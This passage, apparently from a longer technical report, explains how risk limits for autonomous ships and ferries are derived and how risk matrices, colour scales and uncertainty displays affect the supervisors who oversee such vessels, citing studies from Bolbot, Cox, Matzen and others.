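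A person is at risk from the barge only when near it, so Bolbot and colleagues next estimated exposure. They put the average encounter at about 1.7 minutes and assumed, cautiously, that one person meets the barge every day. That person would spend about ten hours a year near it, or 0.115 per cent of the time. Dividing the yearly limit by this share gives a permitted frequency of fatal accidents of 0.00001 / 0.00115 = 0.0087 a year, or one in about 115 years.

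For societal risk, they used an IMO method that ties the permitted number of deaths to the money an activity earns. They used a rate of 0.2 deaths at work per billion dollars of national income, close to the European Union's rate. The barge earns about 612,000 dollars a year, so the permitted number is 0.00012 deaths a year. Ten times that figure is intolerable and a tenth of it is negligible. To allow for accidents that kill up to 30 people, they cut the permitted frequency of single deaths to a quarter.

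| Basis of the limit | Intolerable if more often than once in | Negligible if less often than once in |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, staff | 200 years | 200,000 years |
| Individual risk, other people on the water | 115 years | 11,500 years |
| Societal risk, one death per accident | 820 years | 82,000 years |
| Societal risk, up to 30 deaths per accident | 3,300 years | 330,000 years |

*Permitted frequency of fatal accidents for one barge, rounded.*

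Bolbot and colleagues chose the strictest row. They assumed that at most ten different failures on the barge could kill somebody, and gave each failure a tenth of the allowance, or once in 33,000 years. The frequency scale of their matrix goes up in powers of ten, so they rounded this down to once in 100,000 years.

The method gives a matrix of 25 cells, of which ten are intolerable, nine are tolerable if the owner has reduced the risk as far as practicable, and six are negligible. Its five severity levels run from a thousandth of a death to ten deaths. Ten severe injuries or a loss of about 8 million dollars count as one death, so a kayaker's drowning and the destruction of a lock gate can fall in the same cell.

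The steps are open to inspection, which is a real advantage over a matrix copied from a company handbook. But several of them are choices that could easily have gone another way:

- The societal limit rises with revenue. A barge that earned twice as much could cause twice as many deaths and stay in the same band.
- Using the figure of 0.1 deaths per billion dollars for Norway would halve the limit.
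- In the calculation for single deaths, assuming 20 dangerous failures where Bolbot and colleagues assumed ten halves the limit for each one, from 0.00012 to 0.00006 a year. After rounding, it is ten times stricter.
- The IMO recommends individual limits ten times stricter for novel designs. Bolbot and colleagues did not apply this, because they assume that an autonomous ship must be as safe as a crewed one and need not be safer.

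They also treat one accident with ten deaths as equal to ten accidents with one death each. Many people would disagree, and the study describes an alternative matrix in which every accident with multiple deaths is intolerable, but accidents with a single death are allowed to occur more often.

Bolbot and colleagues show the effect of such choices by comparing their matrix with two others for the same failure, the loss of the barge's collision avoidance system. Under their matrix, the failure is tolerable no more than once in 100,000 years. The limit is once in 200 years under a matrix adapted from one used by the European Maritime Safety Agency, and once in 20 years under one adapted from the classification society DNV. The comparison is rough, since the agency's matrix was for a system on a crewed ship and DNV's was only an example. Bolbot and colleagues find the strictest limit the most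 reasonable for such an important function, but they base this judgement on intuition.

They stress that the matrix is a snapshot, and that somebody must recalculate it when revenue, safety levels or official criteria change. It is also a tool for early design, so red means "change the design". A company that copied the matrix's limits onto a supervisor's screen would still have to work out what red means when the barge is already under way.

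### From a year to the next ten minutes

Converting a yearly risk limit into a limit for one encounter requires assuming how many encounters there will be. In the barge study, the limit for a kayaker or another ship's crew member is 1 in 100,000 a year. Bolbot and colleagues estimate that the barge passes a given swimmer once a year, so that single encounter could carry the full year's risk. Somebody who meets the barge every day could face only 1 in 36.5 million each time, but the software has no information about which of these people is in the water ahead.

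A limit for the vessel as a whole has the same difficulty. Suppose a company allows a ferry one fatal collision in 1,000 years, and the ferry runs 12 hours a day, or 26,280 ten-minute periods a year. Spreading the allowance evenly limits the chance of a fatal collision in each period to about 1 in 26 million. A display with that limit would probably turn red whenever a boat came close.

But the risk is not spread evenly. If almost all of it comes from 100 close encounters a year, each can have a limit of 1 in 100,000, which is over 260 times higher. If traffic then grows to 1,000 close encounters a year and they all reach the limit, the ferry can expect a fatal collision every 100 years without the display ever turning red. In practice most encounters will stay well below the limit, so the company could set a higher one. To find out how much higher, it has to record the readings for some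 months and add them up.

If the company sets one limit for its whole fleet, it must divide the allowance again, among its ferries. If it operates 20 ferries and allows one fatal collision in 1,000 years across all of them, each ferry is allowed one in 20,000 years. Buying another ferry would tighten the limit used on every screen.

Some organisations avoid yearly figures. An aviation risk matrix from the US National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) defines a "frequent" hazard as one that crews meet continuously or often during each mission, and an "occasional" one as sporadic over many missions. These terms are easier to apply before a flight, but they don't account for how often the aircraft flies. A hazard that occurs once in 100 missions occurs every ten years on a drone that flies ten missions a year, and every five days on one that flies 20 a day.

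### Risk matrices and Cox's proof

Live displays also use risk matrices. For example, the status light on NASA's drone ground station is based on one. Each axis of a matrix typically has three to eight bands, which can be words, numbers or a mixture, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*.

The bands can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and loss both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits each scale at 0.5. Low likelihood with low loss is green, high likelihood with high loss is red, and the two mixed cells are amber.

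| | Likelihood | Loss | Likelihood × loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.48 | Yellow |
| Risk B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Red |

Risk A is a third larger than risk B but gets the milder colour, so a supervisor with one ferry at each level of risk would turn first to the ferry at lower risk.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined such errors mathematically and proved that no choice of colours removes them completely. He also observed that military and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

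*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why some green risks are larger than some red ones if a red cell and a green cell share an edge. On a graph of likelihood against loss, points with equal risk form a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher likelihood has to go with a smaller loss. The edges of a matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve through the middle of the shared edge passes through both cells. Some green points then lie above the curve, where the risk is higher, and some red points lie below it.

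Cox therefore asked what a matrix must look like to meet three modest requirements:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A risk that grows steadily in both likelihood and loss passes through yellow on its way from green to red.
- Cells that contain equally large risks get the same colour, at least at the red and green ends of the scale.

A two-by-two matrix fails because a risk that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on both scales can jump from green to red. A three-by-three matrix has only one pattern of three colours that works. The left column (lowest loss) and bottom row (lowest likelihood) are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one pattern that works, with four red cells in the top right corner.

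Even these patterns rank some larger risks below smaller ones. In the three-by-three matrix, a likelihood of 0.95 and a loss of 0.32 give a risk of 0.30, which falls in a green cell, while a likelihood of 0.35 and a loss of 0.35 give a risk of only 0.12, which falls in a yellow one.

Errors become more frequent when severe accidents are rare and mild ones common. Suppose the likelihood and loss of every risk add up to 0.75, and the matrix is again split at 0.5. A likelihood of 0.35 and a loss of 0.4 multiply to 0.14, which falls in green. A likelihood of 0.15 and a loss of 0.6 multiply to only 0.09, but fall in yellow. Under this rule, every yellow risk is smaller than every green one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix. A ferry's risks tend to follow this kind of pattern, since it bumps a pontoon far more often than it sinks a yacht.

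Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for Cox's worst case in data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry. The more severe infections were rarer, as that case requires, but the yellow infections still carried more risk than the green ones. Reversals, with green cases riskier than yellow ones, appeared only after they added invented cases that fitted the trend. They also found a large loss of detail, because the risks in the green cells differed by a factor of 1,000. Their result suggests that Cox's worst case is possible but not typical, though 12 infections are too few to show how often it happens.

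A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the value by ten, reduces the problem. Curves of equal risk become straight diagonals, so a designer can give each diagonal one colour. Bolbot and colleagues use such a scale and state that their matrix meets Cox's requirements. But if each cell covers a tenfold range on both axes, the risks inside it can differ by a factor of 100, so the risk ranges of neighbouring diagonals overlap. A yellow band two diagonals wide keeps green and red apart, but two yellow risks may still be ranked in the wrong order.

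Many risk matrices in use have avoidable flaws. A review of oil industry practice in *Risk management*, from the Journal of Petroleum Technology, found that most of the papers it examined coloured their cells inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. There is no scientific method for choosing the ranges on the axes, and many practitioners take them from company documents.

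Defenders reply that matrices are for situations in which nobody has good figures. Sorting hazards into a matrix makes people discuss how likely each one is and how bad it would be. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that the result can inform decisions but should not drive them. Bolbot and colleagues find matrices useful early in the design of autonomous ships because there are hardly any accident statistics for them. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, accepts that figures are often unavailable but points out that a scale in words still implies a numerical one. It is less clear that the format itself helps, since two online experiments in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found that it is not always better than text.

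This defence is reasonable for a planning meeting but not for most live displays, because a supervisor watching an amber light isn't discussing the risk with anyone. Also, if the software has already computed a probability and a severity, it can multiply them and compare the product with a limit. Sorting them into bands first only discards information.

### Fixed limits and colours that depend on the data

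A designer can also scale the colours to the data, giving the brightest colour to the highest value present, rather than set a fixed limit for each colour. Zeng, Chou and colleagues (2017) did a version of this in *Agent-Centric Risk Assessment*, an early paper on predicting accidents from video. Their neural network gave each of several hundred regions in a video frame a probability of being involved in an accident. To draw a heat map, they averaged the probabilities of all the regions covering each pixel, then coloured high values yellow and low ones blue.

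One study used two sets of test videos, one of viral videos of falls and crashes and one of dashboard camera recordings from Taiwan. The top of the colour scale for each set was the highest probability in that set. As a result, clips without an accident look dim, and a viewer can compare two clips from the same set. But the same yellow can mean different probabilities in the two sets. Each set also has a brightest area, and would have one even if none of its videos showed anything dangerous.

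If software rescales the colours separately for each frame, the riskiest area always appears brightest, however low its risk. On a quiet harbour map, for example, risk might run from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The water at 0.0002 appears bright yellow although nothing there is dangerous. If a speedboat then raises the risk at one spot to 0.1, the yellow water turns dark blue and looks safer to the supervisor, even though its risk has not changed.

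A live display cannot copy Zeng and colleagues' method exactly, because nobody knows a shift's highest value until the shift ends. Designers can use the maximum from past voyages instead, but that makes it a fixed limit, chosen because it was the highest on record, not because anybody judged it unacceptable.

Relative colours are still useful for choosing between options. A planner looking for the least risky route across a bad area needs to see small differences in risk, but a fixed scale might show the whole area as solid red. A supervisor deciding whether to intervene needs fixed limits. Zeng and colleagues used a fixed value for the equivalent decision. In their examples, the system predicts an accident when the probability passes 0.9, whatever the colours on the heat map.

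### What the colours mean in ISO 22324

ISO 22324 is an international standard for colour-coded public warnings, first published in 2015 and revised in 2022. It gives each colour a meaning and an action. Red means danger, and people should take safety action immediately. Yellow means caution, and people should prepare to act. Green means safe, and people don't need to act.

Operational uses differ from this, mostly in the middle colour:

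| Use | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings (ISO 22324) | Safe, no action | Prepare to act | Act immediately |
| Oil industry matrices (JPT) | Acceptable | Monitor, reduce if possible | Unacceptable, mitigation required |
| Workplace matrices (*Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*) | Generally tolerable | Reduce as far as practicable, then decide | Highly undesirable or not tolerable |
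| Accident heat map (Zeng and colleagues) | Between low and high | Highest risk | Not used |

A supervisor who learned what yellow means from public warnings would wait, ready to act, while one who learned it on an oil platform would already be trying to reduce the risk. Nuclear plant staff may plan to spend days in yellow. Someone who moves between these jobs could follow their training correctly and still do the wrong thing.

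The standard is meant for warning the public, so it does not settle the matter for control rooms. Its green means "safe", which is too strong for a supervisor. Green in a risk matrix means that somebody accepts the remaining risk, and a supervisor who took it to mean "safe" might stop watching the ferry. When the display shows red, the appropriate safety action may be to let the ferry finish its own manoeuvre, so the display has to name the action as well as show the colour.

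Other parts of the standard transfer more easily. Grey means no information is available, so using it for unscanned water would fix harbour maps that show that water in the same colour as safe water. Blue is for information only and should not indicate severity, though many heat maps use it for low risk. The standard also advises designers to use as few levels as possible, never more than seven, and to add text, shapes or a fixed position for people who cannot distinguish the colours.

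### Changing a limit during an operation

Suppose a harbour festival brings so many boats that the ferry's status is amber all day. The supervisor can no longer tell an ordinary encounter from a bad one by the colour, and asks for a higher amber limit. Raising it would make bad encounters stand out again, but the display would no longer show that the festival has increased the risk.

In the earlier example, the company allowed 0.001 fatal collisions a year, divided among 100 encounters with a limit of 0.00001 each. If it doubles the limit for 40 encounters during the festival, those 40 could use up to 0.0008. The other 60 could use up to 0.0006, so the total could reach 0.0014, which is 40 per cent over the yearly allowance. A supervisor sees only today's encounters, so somebody who tracks the yearly total has to approve the change.

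Accepting a reading above the limit is often better than moving the limit. For example, the status stays amber, a manager allows the ferry to continue at reduced speed until six o'clock, and the next supervisor on shift can see both the colour and the permission. Nuclear plants work similarly, requiring more senior approval for each more severe colour. A ferry company would need somebody with that authority on call, because an approaching sailing boat requires a quick decision.

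A supervisor who distrusts a sensor or sees children in dinghies should be able to tighten a limit at once, since the usual downside is a delay or some extra warnings. Loosening a limit is riskier, and the person who asks for it is usually under pressure to keep to the timetable. It is reasonable to require a second person's approval, a stated reason and an expiry time, and to mark the changed limit on the screen so that nobody mistakes the new green for the old one.

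The company cannot change limits set by public authorities, such as the Belgian limits for people outside the barge's operation. These limits protect swimmers and kayakers, who have no say in the company's decisions. The company can divide such a limit differently among encounters, but it cannot raise the total, even on a busy day.

If a vessel steers by a risk limit, like the under-ice vehicle described earlier, changing the limit may affect its steering as well as the colours on the screen. For example, if a ferry's controller and display share one limit, a supervisor who raises it to clear an amber light also allows the ferry to pass closer to other boats. Designers can give the controller and display separate limits, so that a supervisor can adjust the warnings without changing how the ferry steers.

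## How do people read colours and uncertainty on a risk display?

Even if a company sets sensible limits, its display can mislead supervisors who read the colours differently from the way the designers intended. Most evidence on this comes from people who looked at still maps and charts, often online, and were not supervising an autonomous vehicle. Findings about eyesight, such as which colours look lighter, should also hold in a control room. Findings about choices are less certain to apply there, because a trained supervisor sees the same display every day, has less time and is responsible for the result.

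### Crossing a colour boundary

Suppose a display shows a ferry in red when its risk reading is 0.5 or higher, and two ferries are red. Slowing the first would lower its reading from 0.52 to 0.48 and turn it amber. Slowing the second would lower its reading from 0.90 to 0.60, so it would stay red. Slowing the second ferry would remove over seven times as much risk, but only slowing the first would change a colour on the display.

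Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman ran randomised studies on whether coloured cells in risk matrices distort people's choices. In their summary of the research, *Which risk should I fix?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people were biased towards moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. They recommend leaving colour out of a matrix that is meant to inform people rather than persuade them.

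The summary doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the bias, so it is evidence only that the bias exists. But the result for numerate people suggests that hiring supervisors who are good with figures won't remove the bias. A similar pattern occurs at nuclear plants, where some utilities postpone maintenance to avoid a yellow period that the rules allow.

A live status light is partly meant to persuade, because it has to get the supervisor's attention. The display could keep the colour and also show what the reading would be after each possible action. The supervisor would then see 0.52 → 0.48 for one ferry and 0.90 → 0.60 for the other.

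The bias probably has more to do with what the colours stand for than with any direct effect of seeing red. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on colour and performance, found mixed evidence for a direct effect. In one group of 50 results from people who briefly saw red before a test of ability, 28 showed no effect and 7 were mixed.

Numbers on the axes can also mislead people. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two randomised online experiments with 1,426 and 1,273 members of the British public. Participants compared flood risks on a matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of impact, where each level stood for five times as much as the one below. For example, they had to decide which of two measures lowered a likelihood more.

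When risk levels are labelled 1 to 5, moving a risk from level 5 to level 4 looks the same as moving it from 2 to 1. When they are labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, the first move is visibly a drop of 500 and the second a drop of 4. In the second experiment, people with the 1-to-5 labels answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 questions correctly, compared with 10.4 for people with the other labels. Researchers usually count an effect of this size (Cohen's f = 0.41) as large.

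The same team designed a matrix whose cells grow towards the high-risk corner. Sutherland and Protopopescu credit this design with 11 correct answers out of 18, against 7 for an ordinary matrix. Almost all of that gain seems to come from better axis labels, since with those labels the ordinary matrix scored 10.9 and the new design 11.1.

This result is relevant to a control room because a ferry's gauge may also have to cover values from one in ten million to one in a thousand. People could misread a gauge marked "level 4" in the same way as they misread the 1-to-5 labels. Training might help, but even with the better labels people got about 40 per cent of the comparisons wrong.

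### Rainbow colours

Many heat maps use a rainbow that runs from blue (low values) to red (high values). A common version blends five equally spaced colours. The table gives their lightness on a standard scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

| Risk value | Colour | Lightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 32 |
| 0.25 | Cyan | 91 |
| 0.5 | Green | 88 |
| 0.75 | Yellow | 97 |
| 1 | Red | 53 |

People can sort greys from dark to light without a legend, but hues have no natural order. Someone who has not learned the order of the rainbow cannot tell whether green means a higher value than blue. Lightness is not a reliable guide either, because along a rainbow scale it rises steeply, stays almost level and then falls. Small differences in risk are hard to see in the green region, where lightness barely changes. The top value, 1, has the same lightness as a value of about 0.12.

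*Good Colour Maps* (2015) attributes much of the problem to yellow in the middle of the scale. Lightness changes direction there, which disrupts the apparent order of the colours and can make a feature appear where the data have none.

In *Examining Implicit Discretization in Spectral Schemes*, Quinan, Padilla and colleagues (2019) tested where people see boundaries between colours. In a laboratory, 56 people looked at an even ramp, a circular gradient and a terrain map of Hawaii, each in three rainbow palettes and in grey. They counted the colours or boundaries they saw, then marked where the boundaries were.

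The ramp has no real edges, but people marked boundaries in much the same places on the rainbow versions, dividing them into bands of uneven width. They marked fewer boundaries on the grey versions and spaced them more evenly. On a harbour map, a supervisor could therefore see an edge where the risk rises smoothly, and route the ferry around it for no reason. The boundaries also shifted between datasets shown in the same palette, so supervisors could not simply learn where the false edges are.

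The usual remedy is a palette that gets steadily lighter or darker as the value rises. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) traces this advice to work by Ware and colleagues. Viridis, a widely used palette of this kind, runs from dark purple through green to bright yellow, so readers can still see the order of its colours on a black-and-white printout.

Making a rainbow colour scale lighten at a steady rate gives its colours a clear order, but people can still see some false edges. Quinan and colleagues tested three rainbow scales, and people saw bands even in the one that lightens evenly. Many of these bands matched places where the colour's strength or hue changes abruptly.

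Some of the evidence against rainbow colours is also weaker than their critics suggest. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* says Borland and Taylor ran controlled experiments in which rainbow colours hid signs of disease in medical images, but Quinan and colleagues call the evidence in Borland and Taylor's paper anecdotal. Quinan and colleagues do cite a separate study by Borkin and colleagues, in which rainbow colours worked poorly for medical experts.

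Much of the remaining disagreement about rainbow palettes comes from studies using different tasks. *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021) compares two experiments. Liu and Heer asked people to judge how far apart colours are on a scale, and concluded that designers should drop the rainbow. Reda and colleagues recommend the rainbow, or another palette with several hues, for reading values in finely detailed data. Quinan and colleagues report that Dasgupta and colleagues found both effects in one group of climate scientists. Rainbow colours made the scientists worse at comparing average values on maps, but the bands of hue made them better at comparing differences between maps.

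A palette that varies only in lightness has the opposite weakness. *A Testing Environment for Continuous Colormaps* (2020) describes experiments by Ware in which people made errors when they tried to read exact values from such a palette. One reason is that the same grey looks lighter beside black than beside white.

A ferry's supervisor mostly needs to see which water is riskier, and a palette ordered by lightness suits that task. The display can print the value at a single point when the supervisor moves the cursor over it.

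### Colour-vision deficiency

About 1 in 12 men and 1 in 200 women of northern European descent have some form of colour-vision deficiency, usually difficulty telling reds from greens. Unless the employer screens for it, a team of ten men from this population has about a 58 per cent chance of including at least one who has it.

Rainbow maps are especially confusing for people with colour-vision deficiency. *A Testing Environment for Continuous Colormaps* cites Light and Bartlein, who demonstrated this with a temperature map of North and South America.

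Traffic-light colours have a similar problem. Common screen versions of green, amber and red have lightness values of about 46, 81 and 53. Someone who relies on lightness sees amber clearly but may confuse green with red, the most dangerous pair to mix up.

The second cue that ISO 22324 recommends solves this. A status light could show a circle marked "normal", a triangle marked "check" and an octagon marked "act". On a map, hatching can mark the water above the acceptability limit if the lines are thin enough to keep the chart readable. The map can also show printed values. *The Effect of Visual and Interactive Representations on Human Performance and Preference*, by Han and Nacenta, includes a heat map with a digit in every coloured cell among the designs it compares. Colour shows the overall pattern and the digits give the values, but a harbour map with thousands of cells has no room for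 them. Designers can quickly check any display by turning a screenshot grey and seeing whether every level is still recognisable.

### Continuous shading or bands

A risk map can change colour gradually or in steps. Gradual shading shows every difference the software has calculated, while steps merge similar values into one colour. Mapmakers have long assumed that steps are easier to read.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Binning 2D Scalar Fields*, Padilla, Quinan and colleagues (2016) tested how dividing a map's shading into bands affects how people read it. About 500 people did the same 12 tasks online, each using one of five versions of a grey map of the same hilly terrain. One version had continuous shading, and the others had bands 10, 20, 30 or 40 metres high. The 40-metre version had about 11 bands.

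| Task | Continuous shading | 40-metre bands |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the highest point | Off by 21 m on average | Off by 14 m |
| Give the lowest height next to a chosen point | Off by 135 m | Off by 86 m |
| Say which of two areas is higher on average | 86% correct, 17 seconds | 63% correct, 21 seconds |
| Find the highest point inside a box | 12 seconds | 17 seconds |

People using continuous shading were faster than people using some of the banded versions in eight of the 12 tasks. They were never clearly more accurate than every banded group, and in some tasks they were less accurate. Bands help people match a colour to the legend and make the highest area stand out as a separate patch. But bands make averages hard to compare, because everything inside a band looks the same.

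Among the intermediate versions, people with 30-metre bands made larger errors than people with 40-metre bands when asked to click on a point at a height of 275 metres. Adding bands therefore doesn't always improve precision.

A ferry moving at three metres per second travels 15 metres in the five seconds lost in finding the highest point. That delay matters little if the supervisor has a minute and a half, but it is serious in the last 20 seconds. Somebody who uses the display every day would be faster, so the direction of the difference is a better guide than its size.

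A green, amber and red map is much coarser than anything tested in this experiment, so it would probably be even worse for comparing two stretches of water. But it is meant to show whether the risk has crossed a limit. A designer could serve both purposes with continuous shading and a single line at the acceptability limit, though Padilla and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Dark areas look more dangerous

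A supervisor may react to how dark a patch is even when a legend gives the probability. In *Transparent Risks Revisited*, Matzen (2025) showed people wildfire maps in shades from pale yellow to brown. Each shade stood for a range of probabilities that the fire would reach that area, and an X marked a house. Participants decided whether to stay or evacuate.

Participants earned 5 cents for each correct decision. Evacuating cost 2 cents, and staying in a house that burned down cost 10. Under these rules, the best strategy was to evacuate whenever the probability was 40 per cent or higher. Nobody told the participants this strategy, and they had no time limit.

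In the first experiment, 96 people saw the usual scale, in which darker means riskier, and a reversed one. Without border lines between the bands, they evacuated in 57 per cent of cases on the usual scale and 63 per cent on the reversed one. People were more willing to leave low-risk areas when those areas were dark. With border lines, the figures were nearly equal, at 60 and 61 per cent.

That could mean people had trouble telling pale bands apart. In the second experiment, Matzen therefore showed 60 new people alternating light and dark bands, which made neighbouring bands easy to distinguish. These people still evacuated more often from a dark band than from a light one with the same probability. The same person might even leave a dark area and stay in a lighter one that was more likely to burn.

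A third experiment, also with 60 people, put the bands on a dark background map, which weakened the effect. For individual bands, the difference remained statistically significant only from 40 to 55 per cent on the coarser maps and from 40 to 50 per cent on the finer ones. These bands lie just above the point where evacuating becomes worthwhile, so the shade mattered most when the decision whether to evacuate was closest.

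Participants also saw some of the risks described in plain sentences, and evacuated in 65 to 67 per cent of those cases. If every band came up equally often, the best strategy would be to evacuate in about two-thirds of cases, so they evacuated about as often as they should have, though not necessarily in the right cases.

Transparent colour can mislead people reading a risk map. Designers like it because the chart stays visible underneath, and they may fade the colour where the model's estimates are uncertain. The water with the least certain estimates then looks safe. In an earlier experiment with the same task, Matzen and colleagues found that people evacuated less often when transparency showed the level of risk than when different hues did. Hatching or grey would mark uncertain areas without making them look safe.

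In Matzen's experiments, people evacuated more readily from light bands on a dark map than from the same bands on a light map. A display that switches to a dark background at night could therefore change how a supervisor responds to the same reading.

The participants had only a few cents at stake, used their own screens and had no training. A supervisor who knows the display well may rely less on first impressions. But the effect appeared even though participants had a legend and as much time as they wanted, and a supervisor with a boat approaching has less chance to check the legend.

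### Ranges, cones and possible paths

A range is the simplest way to show uncertainty. For the two ships in the earlier example, a display could show either a single closest distance of 0.71 nautical miles or a range of 0.47 to 0.97. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes an experiment in which weather maps with ranges led to better precautionary decisions than maps with a single forecast. The ranges did not reduce trust, which the experimenters measured by asking people whether they would use the same type of forecast again.

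People can interpret the same uncertainty display differently. In another experiment described there, people used maps of predicted hazards to choose where to live. Their choices depended on whether the maps showed uncertainty and how they showed it, and people who like taking risks interpreted the uncertainty differently from cautious people. Similarly, two supervisors could see the range of 0.47 to 0.97, with a company minimum of 0.6, and one could act on the lower end while the other relied on the middle. A procedure that states which part of the range to use would remove that difference.

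A map shows a range as an area. The best-known example is the hurricane forecast cone, which the US National Hurricane Center draws to show where the centre of a storm may go over the next few days. It bases the width on past forecast errors, so that the centre stays inside the cone roughly two times out of three. The cone widens because forecasts are less accurate for later days, but a reader can easily think the storm itself will grow. The edge is also misleading, because wind and rain reach far beyond the storm's centre. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hazard Mapper*, note that the public sometimes struggles to interpret the risk areas and the uncertainty on hurricane maps.

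A forecast of the sailing boat's position would have the same shape. Suppose the software can predict the position to within 10 metres half a minute ahead and 40 metres two minutes ahead. The shaded area would grow from 20 to 80 metres across, although the boat is only three metres wide. A supervisor who reads the area as an obstacle might think the harbour is blocked and stop a ferry that has a safe way through. Another might expect the boat to stay inside the area, but if the designer used the hurricane rule, about one in three boats would leave it.

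Blurring the edge shows the probability falling gradually, so the display no longer falsely implies that the risk ends at a line. But it also makes the outer region pale, and Matzen's results suggest that people will underestimate the risk there.

The display could instead draw possible paths, for example as 20 lines that fan out from the boat. The lines show that the boat will follow only one course and that the boat itself does not grow. But a spot under one of the lines may look more dangerous than the gap beside it, although the software picked the lines at random. The lines are also likely to leave out rare events. If the boat has a 1 per cent chance of turning sharply into the ferry's path, a set of 20 random paths includes such a turn only 18 per cent of the time. To make sure the turn appears, the designer would have to add it deliberately and label it as unlikely.

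Frequencies, such as "3 out of 1,000", express uncertainty in words or symbols. The number after "out of" should be the same for all the risks being compared. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* notes that people more often misjudge which of two risks is larger when they see "1 in 200" and "1 in 50" than when both have the same base, as in "5 in 1,000" and "20 in 1,000".

Okan, Stone and colleagues (2019) report that graphs showing only the people affected by a risk tend to make it seem larger than graphs that also show everybody else. For example, three red figures alone look worse than three red figures in a group of 1,000. The risk of a ferry collision may be 1 in 100,000, which is too small to draw in full, so it is more practical to use a sentence that gives the risk and the limit, such as "12 in a million, limit 10 in a million".

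Asking people how sure they feel is a poor way to choose between these displays. Wu and colleagues gave 24 people in Japan official hazard maps and redesigned ones with less clutter and clearer legends. The redesign raised their accuracy from 66 to 75 per cent and cut the time for a set of tasks from about 27 minutes to 20, but they felt no more confident. The experiment changed many features at once and did not compare ways of showing uncertainty. Padilla and colleagues also found no consistent link between the shading people saw and their confidence, although the shading affected their accuracy. To find out whether its supervisors can read a display, a company has to test them on questions with known answers.

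## Do risk displays help people supervise automation?

A supervisor can read a display correctly and still take over at the wrong moment. To find out whether a display helps, experimenters have to put people in charge of automation that is sometimes wrong, then count how often they correctly intervene and how often they correctly hold back. Few experiments do this. In the simulator test of risk contours, for example, people acted earlier, but the test did not show whether they were right to do so.

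Most of the evidence is about transparency, which means showing the supervisor what the automation perceives, intends and expects, and why. A transparent display may include a judgement of risk, for example by marking the most dangerous ship in red, but it also shows the planned route and the reasons for it. If people supervise better with such a display, the risk marking may have contributed little to the improvement.

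Experimenters also measure different outcomes: whether people like the display, how well they understand the situation, how hard the work feels, or how many correct interventions they make. People can like a display, understand the situation better and find the work easy, but still fail to stop a ferry whose plan is wrong.

### Why higher trust is not success

The ferry's plan is either right or wrong, and the supervisor either accepts it or intervenes. That gives four outcomes:

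| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is right | Correct acceptance: the ferry passes safely | Disuse: a needless stop, or a new danger |
| Automation is wrong | Misuse: the ferry hits the sailing boat | Correct rejection: the supervisor prevents the collision |

Calibrated reliance means accepting the automation's decisions when they are right and intervening when they are wrong. Extra trust makes people accept more often in both cases, so it prevents needless stops but also lets more errors through.

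Trust scores and the share of correct decisions can fail to show which of two people is the better supervisor, because some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose a ferry's plan is right in 95 encounters out of 100. A supervisor who trusts it completely accepts every plan and makes five mistakes. A more sceptical supervisor rejects six good plans and catches four of the five bad ones, making seven mistakes. If rejecting a good plan causes a needless stop that costs 500 euros, and accepting a bad one causes a collision that costs 100,000, the trusting supervisor's mistakes cost 500,000 euros and the sceptic's cost 103,000.

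Researchers often use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general willingness to agree. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that the same person accepts. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

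sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Somebody who accepts 84 per cent of both correct and wrong advice has a sensitivity of 0, because they cannot tell the two apart, and a bias of −1, because they agree readily. Somebody who accepts 84 per cent of correct advice and 16 per cent of wrong advice has a sensitivity of 2 and a bias of 0.

An experimenter can calculate either figure only if the automation sometimes makes mistakes. If the automation is always right, the experiment can measure disuse but not whether people would catch an error.

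### Navigators and layers of information

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested a display for supervising collision avoidance on 34 navigators. The navigators had to interpret what an autonomous system was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The researchers compared four levels of transparency, which differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data the display showed.

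The displays grew out of observations of and interviews with 11 navigators, which *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis behind the experiment, describes. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* shows what the layers look like on a radar screen:

- The basic layer shows what the ship will do: its track for the next three steps of six minutes each, its next change of course, and whether it intends to give way.
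- The reasoning layer marks the ship on a collision course in red and another ship that matters for the manoeuvre in orange. It also shows where the supervised ship has room to manoeuvre.
- The input layer marks every ship the system has detected and gives the status of its sensors.

The designers started with the plan because they thought a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The reasons and the data can come afterwards.

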